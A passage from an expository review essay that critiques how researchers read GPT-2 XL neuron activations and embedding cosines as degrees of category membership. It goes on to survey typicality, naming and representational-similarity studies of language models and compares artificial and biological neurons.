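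Pichat and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 low. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, but the midpoint between the same direction and a right angle is 45 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.71. Cosine and angle rank pairs by similarity in the same order, so only convention makes 0.5 the midpoint.

It also weakens one of their reasons for trusting GPT-2 XL's embeddings more than the other three. They point to its higher coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which is 0.42 in layer 0, against 0.13 or 0.14 for the others. Stevens allows this statistic only for ratio scales. A direction shared by all the vectors raises the average cosine and so lowers the coefficient, even if the space separates similar from dissimilar tokens just as well.

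### Yes-or-no people and ordinal neurons

Pichat and colleagues move from yes-or-no category membership in people to levels of membership in neurons, which they describe as a change from a nominal to an ordinal scale.

Psychologists and mathematicians have expressed human category membership in degrees since at least the 1960s, using fuzzy sets, the share of people who say "yes", and ratings. Pichat and colleagues cite Hampton's use of fuzzy logic in their own review of the human research. Whether such numbers measure real degrees of membership is still an open question, as it is for activations. Yes-or-no answers result from one way of asking people, and a researcher could also turn activations into yes or no by choosing a cut-off.

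Activation is an ordinal measure of category membership only if it is higher whenever an input belongs more fully to the category. Only evidence about the neuron can show this. It doesn't follow from the fact that activations are numbers, since the numbers on players' shirts only identify the players. The condition fails for the image neuron that responded to snow at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. It would also fail for a component whose best examples produce mid-range activations. It may well hold for a neuron that responds more strongly to more repetition.

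If activations are ordinal, some of the group's statistics suit them and others do not:

| Analysis | What it assumes about activations |
| --- | --- |
| Rank correlation between activation and cosine | Order |
| Comparison of the 21 highest and 21 lowest pairs | Order |
| Straight-line or exponential curve relating cosine to activation | Equal differences |
| Ties to two decimal places | A fixed unit |
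| Average activation over passages | Equal differences |

The straight-line analysis gives an average slope of 0.06 in layer 0 and 0.04 in layer 1, so cosine rises by that much for each unit of activation. These slopes can't be compared with the average rank correlations, 0.10 and 0.13, although Pichat and colleagues take the higher correlations as a sign that the ordinal analysis fits slightly better. Expressing activations in tenths of a unit would make every slope ten times smaller but leave every rank correlation the same.

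The slopes also give a misleading comparison of the layers, and the rank correlations are a better guide. Layer 1 has higher rank correlations, but its smaller slopes suggest a weaker relationship. A wider spread of activations in layer 1 could explain both differences, and would also fit the smaller number of ties.

The group prefers an exponential curve to a straight line:

y = a + e^(x/b + c)

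where y is the cosine, x is the activation, and a, b and c are constants. Multiplying all activations by a constant, or adding one, changes b and c but leaves a curve of the same form. Taking their square roots does not, so the formula needs at least an interval scale. Pichat and colleagues also base it on graphs that plot cosine against activation rank, which spaces the tokens evenly. If activations climb steeply over the top ranks, cosine could rise exponentially with rank but in a straight line with activation.

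Stevens would have objected to the rank correlations, which he classed under interval scales because they treat successive ranks as equally far apart. However, no rescaling that preserves the order can change the ranks, so these correlations pass his own test of invariance. Kendall's tau, which the group used in a later paper, avoids the objection by counting how many pairs of items are in the same order in both rankings.

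A more serious difficulty is that the group ranked tokens by their average activation over many passages before running any of the tests. Rescaling the activations can change which token has the higher average, just as it can with average ratings. So although the rank tests need only order, the ranking they use depends on more than the order of the activations.

### Comparisons that survive rescaling

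For a single neuron, a researcher could instead rank tokens by their median activation, using the value from one middle passage rather than averaging two. They could also repeatedly draw a random passage for each of two tokens and count how often the first token has the higher activation. Rescaling the activations in a way that preserves their order changes neither result. The second method also shows how much the two tokens' activations overlap, which would help with words like "had" that activate a neuron only in some contexts.

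One can compare different neurons using a token's rank within each neuron, or a rank correlation calculated separately for each. Raw activations become comparable when each is multiplied by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, which gives the size of the neuron's contribution to the next vector. Doubling the activation while halving the weights leaves this product unchanged. The product measures influence within the layer, which may have little to do with category membership.

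Cosines are most useful for ordering pairs within one embedding space, especially if that order agrees with people's judgements. The average cosines in Pichat's four embedding spaces differ and cannot be compared directly, but the direction of a trend can be compared because it does not depend on those averages. In all four spaces, cosines were higher among the most active tokens.

The safest way to compare people's ratings with a neuron's activations is by rank order. Suppose people rate a robin a better example of a bird than an owl, and an owl a better example than a penguin, and a neuron's activations for the three words are 5, 4.8 and 1. The two orders agree. The small gap between the activations for "robin" and "owl" doesn't show that the neuron separates the two birds less than people do, because ratings and activations have no common unit.

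## Typicality and category structure in whole networks

A language model could rank robins above penguins as examples of birds even if none of its neurons did so alone, because its information about birds may lie in many neurons at once. Many researchers therefore compare people's typicality ratings with something they can measure in the network as a whole. They have used at least five measures:

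| Measure | How to obtain it for "robin" | What else can affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output probability | Show an image classifier a robin and record the probability it gives to "bird" | The quality of the photograph and the other categories available |
| Sentence probability | Record how probable the model finds "bird" after "A robin is a" | How often people write anything so obvious |
| Cosine | Compare the vectors for "robin" and "bird" | How people use the word "bird" itself |
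| Prompted rating | Ask the model how good an example of a bird a robin is | The wording, and any published ratings in the training data |
| Naming | Ask for a bird many times and count the robins | How strongly training favours a single answer |

These measures may disagree. A model that always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree might still rate a maple as equally typical, and a model that gives sensible ratings might have cosine similarities that reveal little about typicality.

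### From photographs to sentences

Much of the early work used photographs. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues found that networks trained only to classify images could predict people's typicality ratings quite well, unlike simpler computer vision models. In 2020 Ruairidh Battleday, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used such networks' vectors for 10,000 photographs as positions in a space, then fitted two kinds of psychological model, prototype and exemplar, to over 500,000 human category choices. Both kinds did well, whereas exemplar models had usually fitted better than prototype models in experiments with simple artificial items.

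Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, defined an image's typicality as its distance from a prototype, with more weight on the features that matter most for the category. They computed the prototype by averaging only typical members, so they had to identify typical members before they could measure typicality.

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, adapted for language models the experiments in which people confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "A penguin is a bird". They measured the probability a model gave to "bird" after "A robin is a" and after "A penguin is a". The predicted word is the same in both cases, so the probability can't be higher for the robin merely because "robin" is a more common word than "penguin".

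Across 565 items that Rosch's students had rated in 1975, the rank correlation between probability and typicality was between 0.24 and 0.41, depending on the model. Larger models mostly had higher correlations. For comparison, Misra and colleagues tested a program that only counts sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. Its correlation was the lowest, but those of several of the smaller networks were barely higher, so much of the effect may come from memorised phrases.

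They also tested whether models generalise more readily from typical members, as people do. If so, a model should assign a higher probability to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax" than after "Penguins can dax". But models also tend to repeat "can dax" about any category, and to respond to the words of the first sentence regardless of their order. These two tendencies accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores. After correcting for them, the researchers still found a modest effect of typicality.

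Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the sentence test with 50 variants of each model, each made by switching off a random tenth of its units. They also calculated the correlation between typicality and probability within each category, because a model may give "bird" a higher probability than "furniture" whatever the item. Nearly all the correlations were significant, but they varied greatly between categories, and the correlation for tools was not significant in three models. In categories whose members were common in the training text, typicality explained up to about 20% of the variation in probability. The frequency of individual items doesn't seem to explain the correlations, since it was unrelated to typicality in BERT's training text.

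With all categories combined, the unaltered models showed a stronger effect than their variants, so Roberts and colleagues conclude that tests on single models tend to exaggerate it. But the variants share nearly all their weights, so they are not much like 50 people. Using more variants makes a result look more certain without adding new items or independently trained networks.

The effect was stronger in models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, than in models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2. Variants of the gap-filling models differed more from one another on untypical items, whereas variants of the next-word models differed more on typical ones. Roberts and colleagues speculate that this is because people rarely bother to write "A sparrow is a bird", in which case a sentence's probability partly reflects whether people think it worth writing down.

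### Good categories, weak typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison with the classic ratings. They digitised the data from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, 1,049 items in 34 categories in total, and tested more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They needed the models' vectors, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

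They first checked whether the vectors fall into human categories. They used k-means to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories, placing each item in the group whose centre was nearest. They then compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

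The average score was about 0.55 in each model's best layer, so the models recovered much of the human grouping. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The results for the initial embeddings are less clear, because Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 but much lower scores in their breakdown by dataset, from 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and mostly below 0.05 for the Llama models.

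They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of its training. Its score rose from near zero to about 0.45 early on and then improved slowly, while the best-scoring layer changed from the 29th to the 23rd.

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues took the cosine between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with people's ratings. These are some of the rank correlations for the initial embeddings:

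| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Most models' correlations were below 0.2. Word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector, did better than nearly all the modern language models. The correlations were usually lower still in the layers that separated the categories best. BERT-large's, for example, fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but largely miss their internal structure.

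They also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β × D

where I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. For example, it takes 3 bits to identify one of eight items. If the items form two groups of four, knowing the group leaves 2 bits to find, so I(X;C) is 1. A lower L means a better balance between few groups and tight ones. With β set to 1, the groups found by k-means always had a lower L than the human categories.

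This result largely follows from the method. K-means searches for groups that make D small in the model's own space, and nobody chose the human categories for that purpose. With the same number of groups, the human categories will almost always have a larger D, whatever people's concepts are like. The balance between the two terms is also arbitrary, because doubling all the vectors would quadruple D and leave I(X;C) unchanged. The comparison of L therefore doesn't support Shani and colleagues' suggestion that people's "inefficient" categories preserve nuance that helps with flexible reasoning, though the suggestion may be true.

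### Whether a category's name can stand for its prototype

The weak typicality correlations are more interesting, but what they show depends on whether the cosine similarity between "robin" and "bird" fairly measures how typical a robin is.

The average of the members' vectors would represent a category's prototype better than the vector for the category's name. The word "bird" has uses of its own, as in "bird feeder" and "early bird", and "furniture" is used differently in a sentence from "chair". Shani and colleagues describe comparing items with category names, but the captions to their detailed results mention the category's centre, so it is not entirely clear which comparison some of the figures represent.

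Shani and colleagues seem to have calculated one correlation across all categories, which Roberts and colleagues had avoided. Pooling the categories in this way probably lowers the correlations too. They report a correlation of 0.086 with Rosch's 1975 ratings as significant. That is about the minimum for significance over some 550 items, whereas a single category of 55 items would need about 0.27.

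Suppose three birds and three pieces of furniture both have typicalities of 3, 2 and 1, where 3 is the most typical. If the birds' cosines with "bird" are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and the furniture's cosines with "furniture" are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the order of the cosines matches the order of typicality perfectly within each category. But the rank correlation across all six items is only 0.48, because every bird has a higher cosine than every piece of furniture.

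Another possible problem is that models split many items into pieces, and averaging the vectors of "ostr" and "ich" may not give a good vector for an ostrich. This probably isn't the main explanation, because BERT and Gemma both split each item into 1.65 tokens on average, yet BERT-large had clearly higher correlations than most Gemma models.

The results for word2vec show that the test can detect typicality in some models. However, word2vec's training works directly on dot products between word vectors, so cosines should suit it. In a model like Llama, the initial embedding is only the input to dozens of layers that can use it in other ways.

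GPT-2's agreement with human typicality ratings depends heavily on the measure used. In the sentence test by Misra and colleagues, every language model, including GPT-2, had a correlation of at least 0.24 with Rosch's 1975 ratings. Cosine similarities from two versions of GPT-2 had correlations between 0.06 and 0.12 with almost the same ratings.

When models are prompted to rate typicality, their ratings come even closer to people's. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings agreed with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. The models and items differ from those in the cosine tests, and a model may have seen published ratings during training. Even so, large models probably encode a good deal about typicality that the cosine with a category's name does not pick up.

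### Choosing a name

People's categories also affect what they call things. Someone who sees a beagle will usually call it a dog rather than an animal or a beagle. In 1976, Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) tested whether two models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, also prefer basic-level names. The researchers gave the models 50 photographs from each of 565 basic-level categories and asked for a description of the main subject "in minimal words".

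Llama's descriptions contained the basic-level word 60% of the time and Molmo's 52%. Both models used it slightly more often for living things than for other objects, which fits some of the research on people. Asking the models to answer as experts lowered the rates to 54% and 49%, much as real experts tend to use more specific names.

The evidence for a preference is weaker than it looks. Sawyer and colleagues treat every description without the expected word as more general or more specific, but the model could also have used a synonym or made a mistake. The expert prompt also made the model claim a profession before describing the picture, all within 30 tokens, so some descriptions may have been cut short. A better test would count how often each model used the specific and the general names.

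Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta, and gave eight models the same task. For each thing, they ranked the answers by availability, which is higher when more people give an answer and when they give it earlier. The overlap between the models' top five answers and people's was at most 24%, and the best model gave the same top answer as people for only 25% of the things. Some disagreement is to be expected, since the top answer changed for 23% of the things when the researchers ranked the same people's answers only by how many people had given them.

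Many of the models' answers were not real kinds. The proportion of answers that occurred anywhere in a large collection of Italian text ranged from 53% for the weakest model to 82% for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The Llama model produced "thirteen-armed candelabrum", apparently by generalising from phrases such as "five-armed candelabrum".

The models did better when they only had to recognise a category. Given a list such as ten kinds of fir, the best model picked the right category out of 187 in 98% of cases. Many of the names helped by containing the answer, as "Christmas fir" does. But when the models had to choose among 12 broader categories, such as plants and vehicles, none was right more than 64% of the time.

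Pedrotti and colleagues tested typicality with pairs of sentences such as "A glass tumbler is a type of glass" and "A shot glass is a type of glass". They counted a model as correct if the sentence with the more available item had lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicted its text better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was correct for 73% of the categories for which people had named few kinds and 61% of those for which they had named many, where guessing would give 50%. The Italian data had not been published before, so the models couldn't have memorised them. But the score covers the whole sentence, so a common or predictable item name could lower the perplexity without being typical. Misra and colleagues had avoided this problem by scoring only the category word.

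### Ninety-five per cent oak

The newest models appear in *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which covers 105 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5. Parikh ran each of 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times on each model. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. The one-word limit does not explain this, since oak was just as dominant when the models could answer freely.

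People's answers vary much more. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers people gave in an earlier study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's. For example, 31% of people named oak first. When naming fruits, 14% of people said orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

The comparison isn't exact, because the people were American students around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and each person counted once, whereas each model replied eight times. But the gap remains if each model also counts only once. In the 14 categories with complete human data, 75% of models and 34% of people then gave the top answer.

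The concentration alone doesn't show that models order the members of a category differently from people. Suppose people name four trees with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising each number to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003. The order is the same, but the first tree now has most of the probability. The results of a naming test therefore depend on both how a model ranks the examples and how unevenly it spreads probability across them.

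Parikh's results suggest that training after the initial stage mainly changes how often a model gives the favourite answer, rather than whether it ranks that answer first. In one version of OLMo, the share of answers that matched the other models' favourite rose from 23% to 54% when developers trained the model on example conversations. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions. But when Parikh compared the probabilities of about six popular answers in each category, the model ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories both before and after that training.

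The models' order also differs from people's, though. With one vote per model, models and people had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. For fruit, models that didn't choose apple usually chose mango rather than orange. Word frequency doesn't explain the models' top answers either. In only 14 of the 96 categories did their most common answer have the highest word frequency of all the answers they gave.

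### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Typicality concerns one item and one category, but researchers can also study category structure by comparing similarities among many items. Du and colleagues did this in 2025 with an odd-one-out task, in which a person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects how alike the other two seem, as the other options did when people compared countries with Austria.

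*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) summarises the study by Du and colleagues, which used 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. The judgements cover less than 1% of the more than one billion possible sets of three objects, so Du and colleagues fitted a vector of 66 numbers to each object so that the vectors would predict the choices. Many dimensions of the models' vectors were easy to interpret, such as one for animals, and the models' vectors agreed strongly with those fitted to people's choices. Here too, the models' answers look more human than their cosines with category names would suggest.

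Researchers often make such comparisons with representational similarity analysis. They list how dissimilar every pair of items is in one system, do the same in another, and correlate the two lists. For example, suppose a person rates the dissimilarity of robin and sparrow as 1, robin and chair as 8, and sparrow and chair as 9. If a network's distances for the same pairs are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, the pairs are in the same order in both lists, so the rank correlation is 1. The two systems don't need to have the same dimensions, so the method can compare a network with ratings, brain activity or another network.

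Two systems can get a high score even if they disagree about the structure inside categories, because most pairs of items come from different categories. With 34 categories of 31 items each, there are 554,931 pairs, of which only about 3% are within a category. If two systems agreed that birds differ from tools but disagreed completely about which birds are alike, the disagreement would have little effect on the score.

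Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, show this with 20 artificial points in five classes. When they shuffled the points within each class, the overall score was still 0.93, but the score for close neighbours alone was −0.16. When they instead moved the classes but kept the arrangement within each one, the overall score fell to 0.14, while the score for close neighbours was 1.

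Real models show a milder form of the first pattern. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models using sentences from the web. The average agreement score between models was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 when they counted the closest neighbours alone. Models therefore agree much more about which sentences are very different than about the finer distinctions among similar ones. Typicality may depend on these finer distinctions, but the study compared models with one another, not with people.

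Agreement also depends on the items and the source of the dissimilarities. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models answer 40 questions about each of 240 sentences, such as how sarcastic or sentimental it was. GPT-4's average ratings for each kind of sentence mostly correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90. Its correlations were somewhat lower in the representational analysis, at 0.50 to 0.85. A small Llama model's correlations fell much further, to almost zero for sarcastic sentences.

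Averaging many sentences removes noise, which should make the first kind of correlation higher. Noise can't explain the whole gap, because two halves of the human group agreed at 0.75 or more in the representational analysis. But the researchers calculated every dissimilarity, including the models', from ratings, so the result concerns patterns in the models' answers, which may differ from patterns in their internal vectors.

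Similar overall performance can also hide differences between dimensions. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models rate 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions, such as space, emotion and animacy (how far a word concerns living things). They used the ratings to predict how closely listeners' brain activity followed that of a storyteller. Overall, the models' ratings predicted this about as well as people's ratings did, and larger models were closer to people. However, the patterns differed most for animacy, emotion and social meaning. Animacy separates birds from furniture, so a difference there could matter for everyday categories.

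### Networks that use Tversky's rule

These studies all look for human-like structure in ordinary networks. Another approach is to build a psychological theory of similarity into the network. Most layers rely on dot products, which can't reproduce the asymmetries in people's similarity judgements. Tversky's contrast model can, but it is hard to use in a network because it relies on sets of features that an item either has or lacks, while training adjusts a network's numbers in small steps.

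*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) solves this by representing each feature as a learned vector. An object has a feature if its dot product with the feature's vector is positive, and the size of the dot product measures how much of the feature it has. In one version, the network measures what two objects have in common by taking the smaller of their amounts for each shared feature and adding these up. It also adds up the amounts of the features that only one of them has. It then combines the totals using Tversky's formula, with weights that it also learns.

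Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two objects are a = (3, 1) and b = (2, −1). Object a has 3 of the first feature and b has 2, so their common part is the smaller amount, 2. Only a has the second feature, with an amount of 1. Suppose also that common features have a weight of 1, features only the subject of the comparison has a weight of 0.5, and features only the other object has a weight of 0.1. The similarity of a to b is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the similarity of b to a is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The object with fewer features is more similar to the one with more than the reverse, just as people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea.

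A Tversky layer uses Tversky's measure of similarity to compare its input with a set of learned prototypes. Doumbouya and colleagues put one at the end of ResNet-50, an image network, and tested it on photographs of bird species. When they trained only the last layer, accuracy was higher with the Tversky layer than with the standard last layer (44.9% against 36.0%). When they trained the whole network from its usual starting point, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 83.7% and 83.6%. The Tversky versions also had more parameters, which may explain some of the gain.

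In a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, Tversky layers reduced perplexity from 134 to 118 with 28.5% fewer parameters. A second design, which used the token embeddings as prototypes, reduced it from 136 to 126 with 34.8% fewer parameters. But the training text, the Penn Treebank, has only about a million words, so an ordinary network with fewer parameters might also have improved by memorising less. When training started from OpenAI's trained GPT-2, the second design did slightly worse than the original, with a perplexity of 20.5 compared with 20.0, despite having 20% more parameters.

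In the trained networks, the input's own features had more weight than the prototype's, which matches the asymmetry Tversky proposed for people. The prototypes for handwritten digits were easier to recognise than the weights of an ordinary layer. The prototype for 7, for instance, had both the small stroke at the top left and the bar across the middle that only some people write. Because it combined the features of all the variants, it was more like an ideal than an average.

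These experiments measure accuracy, perplexity and ease of interpretation, but don't compare the networks' similarity scores with people's similarity judgements. A direct test would give a Tversky network the pairs of countries that Tversky and Gati used and check whether its asymmetries go in the same direction as people's.

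## The analogy between biological and artificial neurons

Pichat and colleagues justify treating a token's activation as its degree of category membership partly by comparing artificial neurons with biological ones. A biological neuron has a transfer function, which relates the input it receives to how much it fires. They say this function sharpens the contrast between inputs that belong to the neuron's category and inputs that don't, and they regard an artificial neuron's activation function as its counterpart.

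### Neurons as logical statements

A biological neuron receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses. Most of these are on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. If the combined input is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to other cells.

The parallel between neurons and calculation goes back to McCulloch and Pitts's *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at about the same time, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. A neuron's firing could then stand for the statement that its proper stimulus had occurred, and a network could combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not".

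One of their examples is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin for a moment. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if a heat receptor has just fired, or if a cold receptor fired and then stopped. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor fires twice in a row. A brief touch of something cold therefore activates the heat neuron, although the object doesn't belong to the category of hot things.

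McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons either fire or do not, so the original analogy fits yes-or-no category membership better than graded membership. Later modellers introduced graded outputs by treating a unit's output as a firing rate or a probability of firing. McCulloch and Pitts denied that their formal equivalence was "a factual explanation" of the nervous system, because they thought learning and changes in sensitivity depended on continuous electrical and chemical processes.

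### What higher gain does

For the claim about contrast, Pichat and colleagues cite *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects* (Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen, 1990). It concerns dopamine and norepinephrine, chemicals that make brain cells respond more strongly to both excitation and inhibition. The output of a unit in the model is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Gx + B)))

where x is the unit's net input and B is a constant. G is the gain, which sets how steeply the output rises. The output lies between 0 and 1 and represents the cell's probability of firing.

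Suppose B is −1 and the input is 1 when a signal is present and −1 when it is absent. Raising the gain from 1 to 2 changes the output from 0.50 to 0.73 with a signal and from 0.12 to 0.05 without one. The contrast is much greater, as Pichat and colleagues say.

But Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proved that higher gain doesn't make a single unit any better at telling signal from noise. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 also affects the input, and that signals are present half the time. The best rule is to answer "signal" whenever the input is above 0, which is right 84% of the time. At either gain, the output is above 0.27 exactly when the input is above 0, so someone who sees only the output can also be right 84% of the time. The same holds for any function that always rises with its input, because it preserves the order of the inputs.

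Higher gain helps when a second unit receives the first unit's output together with fresh noise. In the simplest case, only the second unit's input has noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first unit's two outputs are 0.38 apart at a gain of 1 and 0.68 apart at a gain of 2. With a cut-off halfway between them, the second unit's error rate falls from 17% to 4%.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also trained a network on an attention test in which people watch a series of letters and report any letter that appears twice in a row. They adjusted the noise and the threshold so that the network made about as many errors as people do. Raising the gain from 1.0 to 1.1 then reduced missed targets from 13.0% to 6.6%, while false alarms hardly changed. Misses fell by a similar amount, from 11.7% to 5.5%, in people who took the stimulant methylphenidate. Raising the gain of the final unit alone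 made no difference.

This result does not seem to support the argument about GPT-2 XL. The benefit depends on noise entering between units, and nothing adds random noise between GPT-2 XL's layers when it processes a text. Its activation function is also fixed, whereas chemicals in the brain change a cell's gain from moment to moment. In *Spiking Neural Models of Neurons and Networks for Perception, Learning, Cognition*, Grossberg describes another kind of contrast enhancement, in which a network suppresses weak activity as noise and amplifies the rest. But that happens in recurrent networks, whose cells feed signals back to one another, and neurons in the same feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL have no such connections.

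Sharper contrast would also tend to remove degrees of membership from the output. If a robin gave a bird unit an input of 3 and a penguin gave it an input of 1, the outputs would be 0.88 and 0.50 at a gain of 1, but 1.00 and 0.98 at a gain of 5. At very high gain, the unit's output is in effect either 0 or 1. If the purpose of the transfer function were to separate members from non-members, a function that did this well would make the output a poor measure of each member's degree of membership.

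Even in this model, a unit's output does not naturally represent a degree of membership. A unit that receives no input has an output of 0.27. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues interpret this as the cell's baseline firing rate, and it would be odd to call it 27% membership.

### Comparing the two kinds of neuron

Pichat and colleagues extend the parallel to the weights, which they compare to the amount of neurotransmitter that a synapse releases. Both kinds of neuron do combine many inputs, give some more influence than others, and produce an output that is not simply proportional to the total. They differ in most other ways:

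| | Neuron in a brain | Neuron in GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | A series of spikes | One number for each token |
| Sign | A firing rate can't be negative, and most cells either excite or inhibit all the cells they reach | Activations can be slightly negative, and outgoing weights can have either sign |
| Timing | The order of inputs and the gaps between them affect the response | All the inputs arrive as one vector |
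| Combining inputs | Dendrites transform inputs before they reach the cell body | A single weighted sum |
| Learning | Synapses change throughout life | Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed |

The difference in sign also affects the order of activations. GELU falls slightly below zero and then rises towards it as its input becomes more negative. An input of −1 gives −0.159 and an input of −3 gives −0.004, so the token that matches the weights less well has the higher activation. This matters little for the 100 most active tokens, but it makes activation a doubtful measure of how far other tokens fall outside the category.

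The weighted sum is probably the biggest simplification. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how large an artificial network had to be to imitate one brain cell. A standard simplified model of a neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total decay and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted this model's spikes almost perfectly, to the millisecond. Imitating a detailed simulation of a cell from a rat's cortex took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each.

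The published version of *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to imitate one simulated cortical neuron. One hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, whose effect at one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from ELSC at the Hebrew University, equates one cell with 600 to 900 artificial neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that models of human cells are harder to imitate than models of rat cells.

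These figures need some caution. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the imitation was already nearly as good with four layers. The researchers imitated a simulation, not a living cell, and tried to predict every spike. A smaller network might be enough to predict only the average firing rate, which is what activation usually stands for. It is also unclear how much of this complexity the brain uses.

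A clearer difference is that some brain cells can do things that no single weighted sum can. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, describe research on human cells in which one branch of a dendrite could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. Suppose an artificial neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b responds whenever its weighted sum is above 0. To respond to each input alone, it needs

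w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

and to stay silent for neither input and for both, it needs

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four. A single brain cell could therefore pick out a category that no such artificial neuron could pick out from the same inputs. A small network may be a better counterpart to a brain cell than a single artificial neuron is.

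The two kinds of neuron also seem to learn differently. Training a language model sends an error signal backwards through every layer. Hu and colleagues note that researchers consider this implausible in brains because it would need matching feedback pathways. They discuss models in which each cell instead learns from signals that reach its own dendrites. This difference matters less for the argument about membership, since two neurons could acquire the same weights in different ways and then respond identically.

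### Cells that respond to cats, dogs and actresses

Some brain cells respond to categories. Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2002), in *Visual categorization and the primate prefrontal cortex*, trained monkeys to sort computer-generated animals into cats and dogs. The pictures were blends, so the researchers could set the boundary exactly and make two animals on opposite sides of it look more alike than two on the same side. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded according to category. *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2001), an earlier report on this research, adds that the cells' activity reflected new categories after a monkey had learned to sort the same pictures differently.

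The category cells' firing was close to yes or no, with little sign of grading by typicality. They tended to fire about as much for an animal that was 60% dog as for a pure dog, and clearly differently for one that was 60% cat. This may be because the task had a sharp boundary and rewarded a choice between two answers. Cells might behave differently for a category like furniture, which nobody learns this way.

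Firing is more graded in the inferior temporal cortex, an earlier stage of visual processing, but it does not obviously vary with degree of category membership. Cromer, Roy and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Premotor Cortex Neuronal Activity Visual Categorization*, note that this region does not seem to favour category over physical appearance. In 2006 David Leopold and colleagues found that many face cells in the region fired more strongly the further a face departed from the average face. If the average face is the prototype, those cells respond least to the most typical member of the category.

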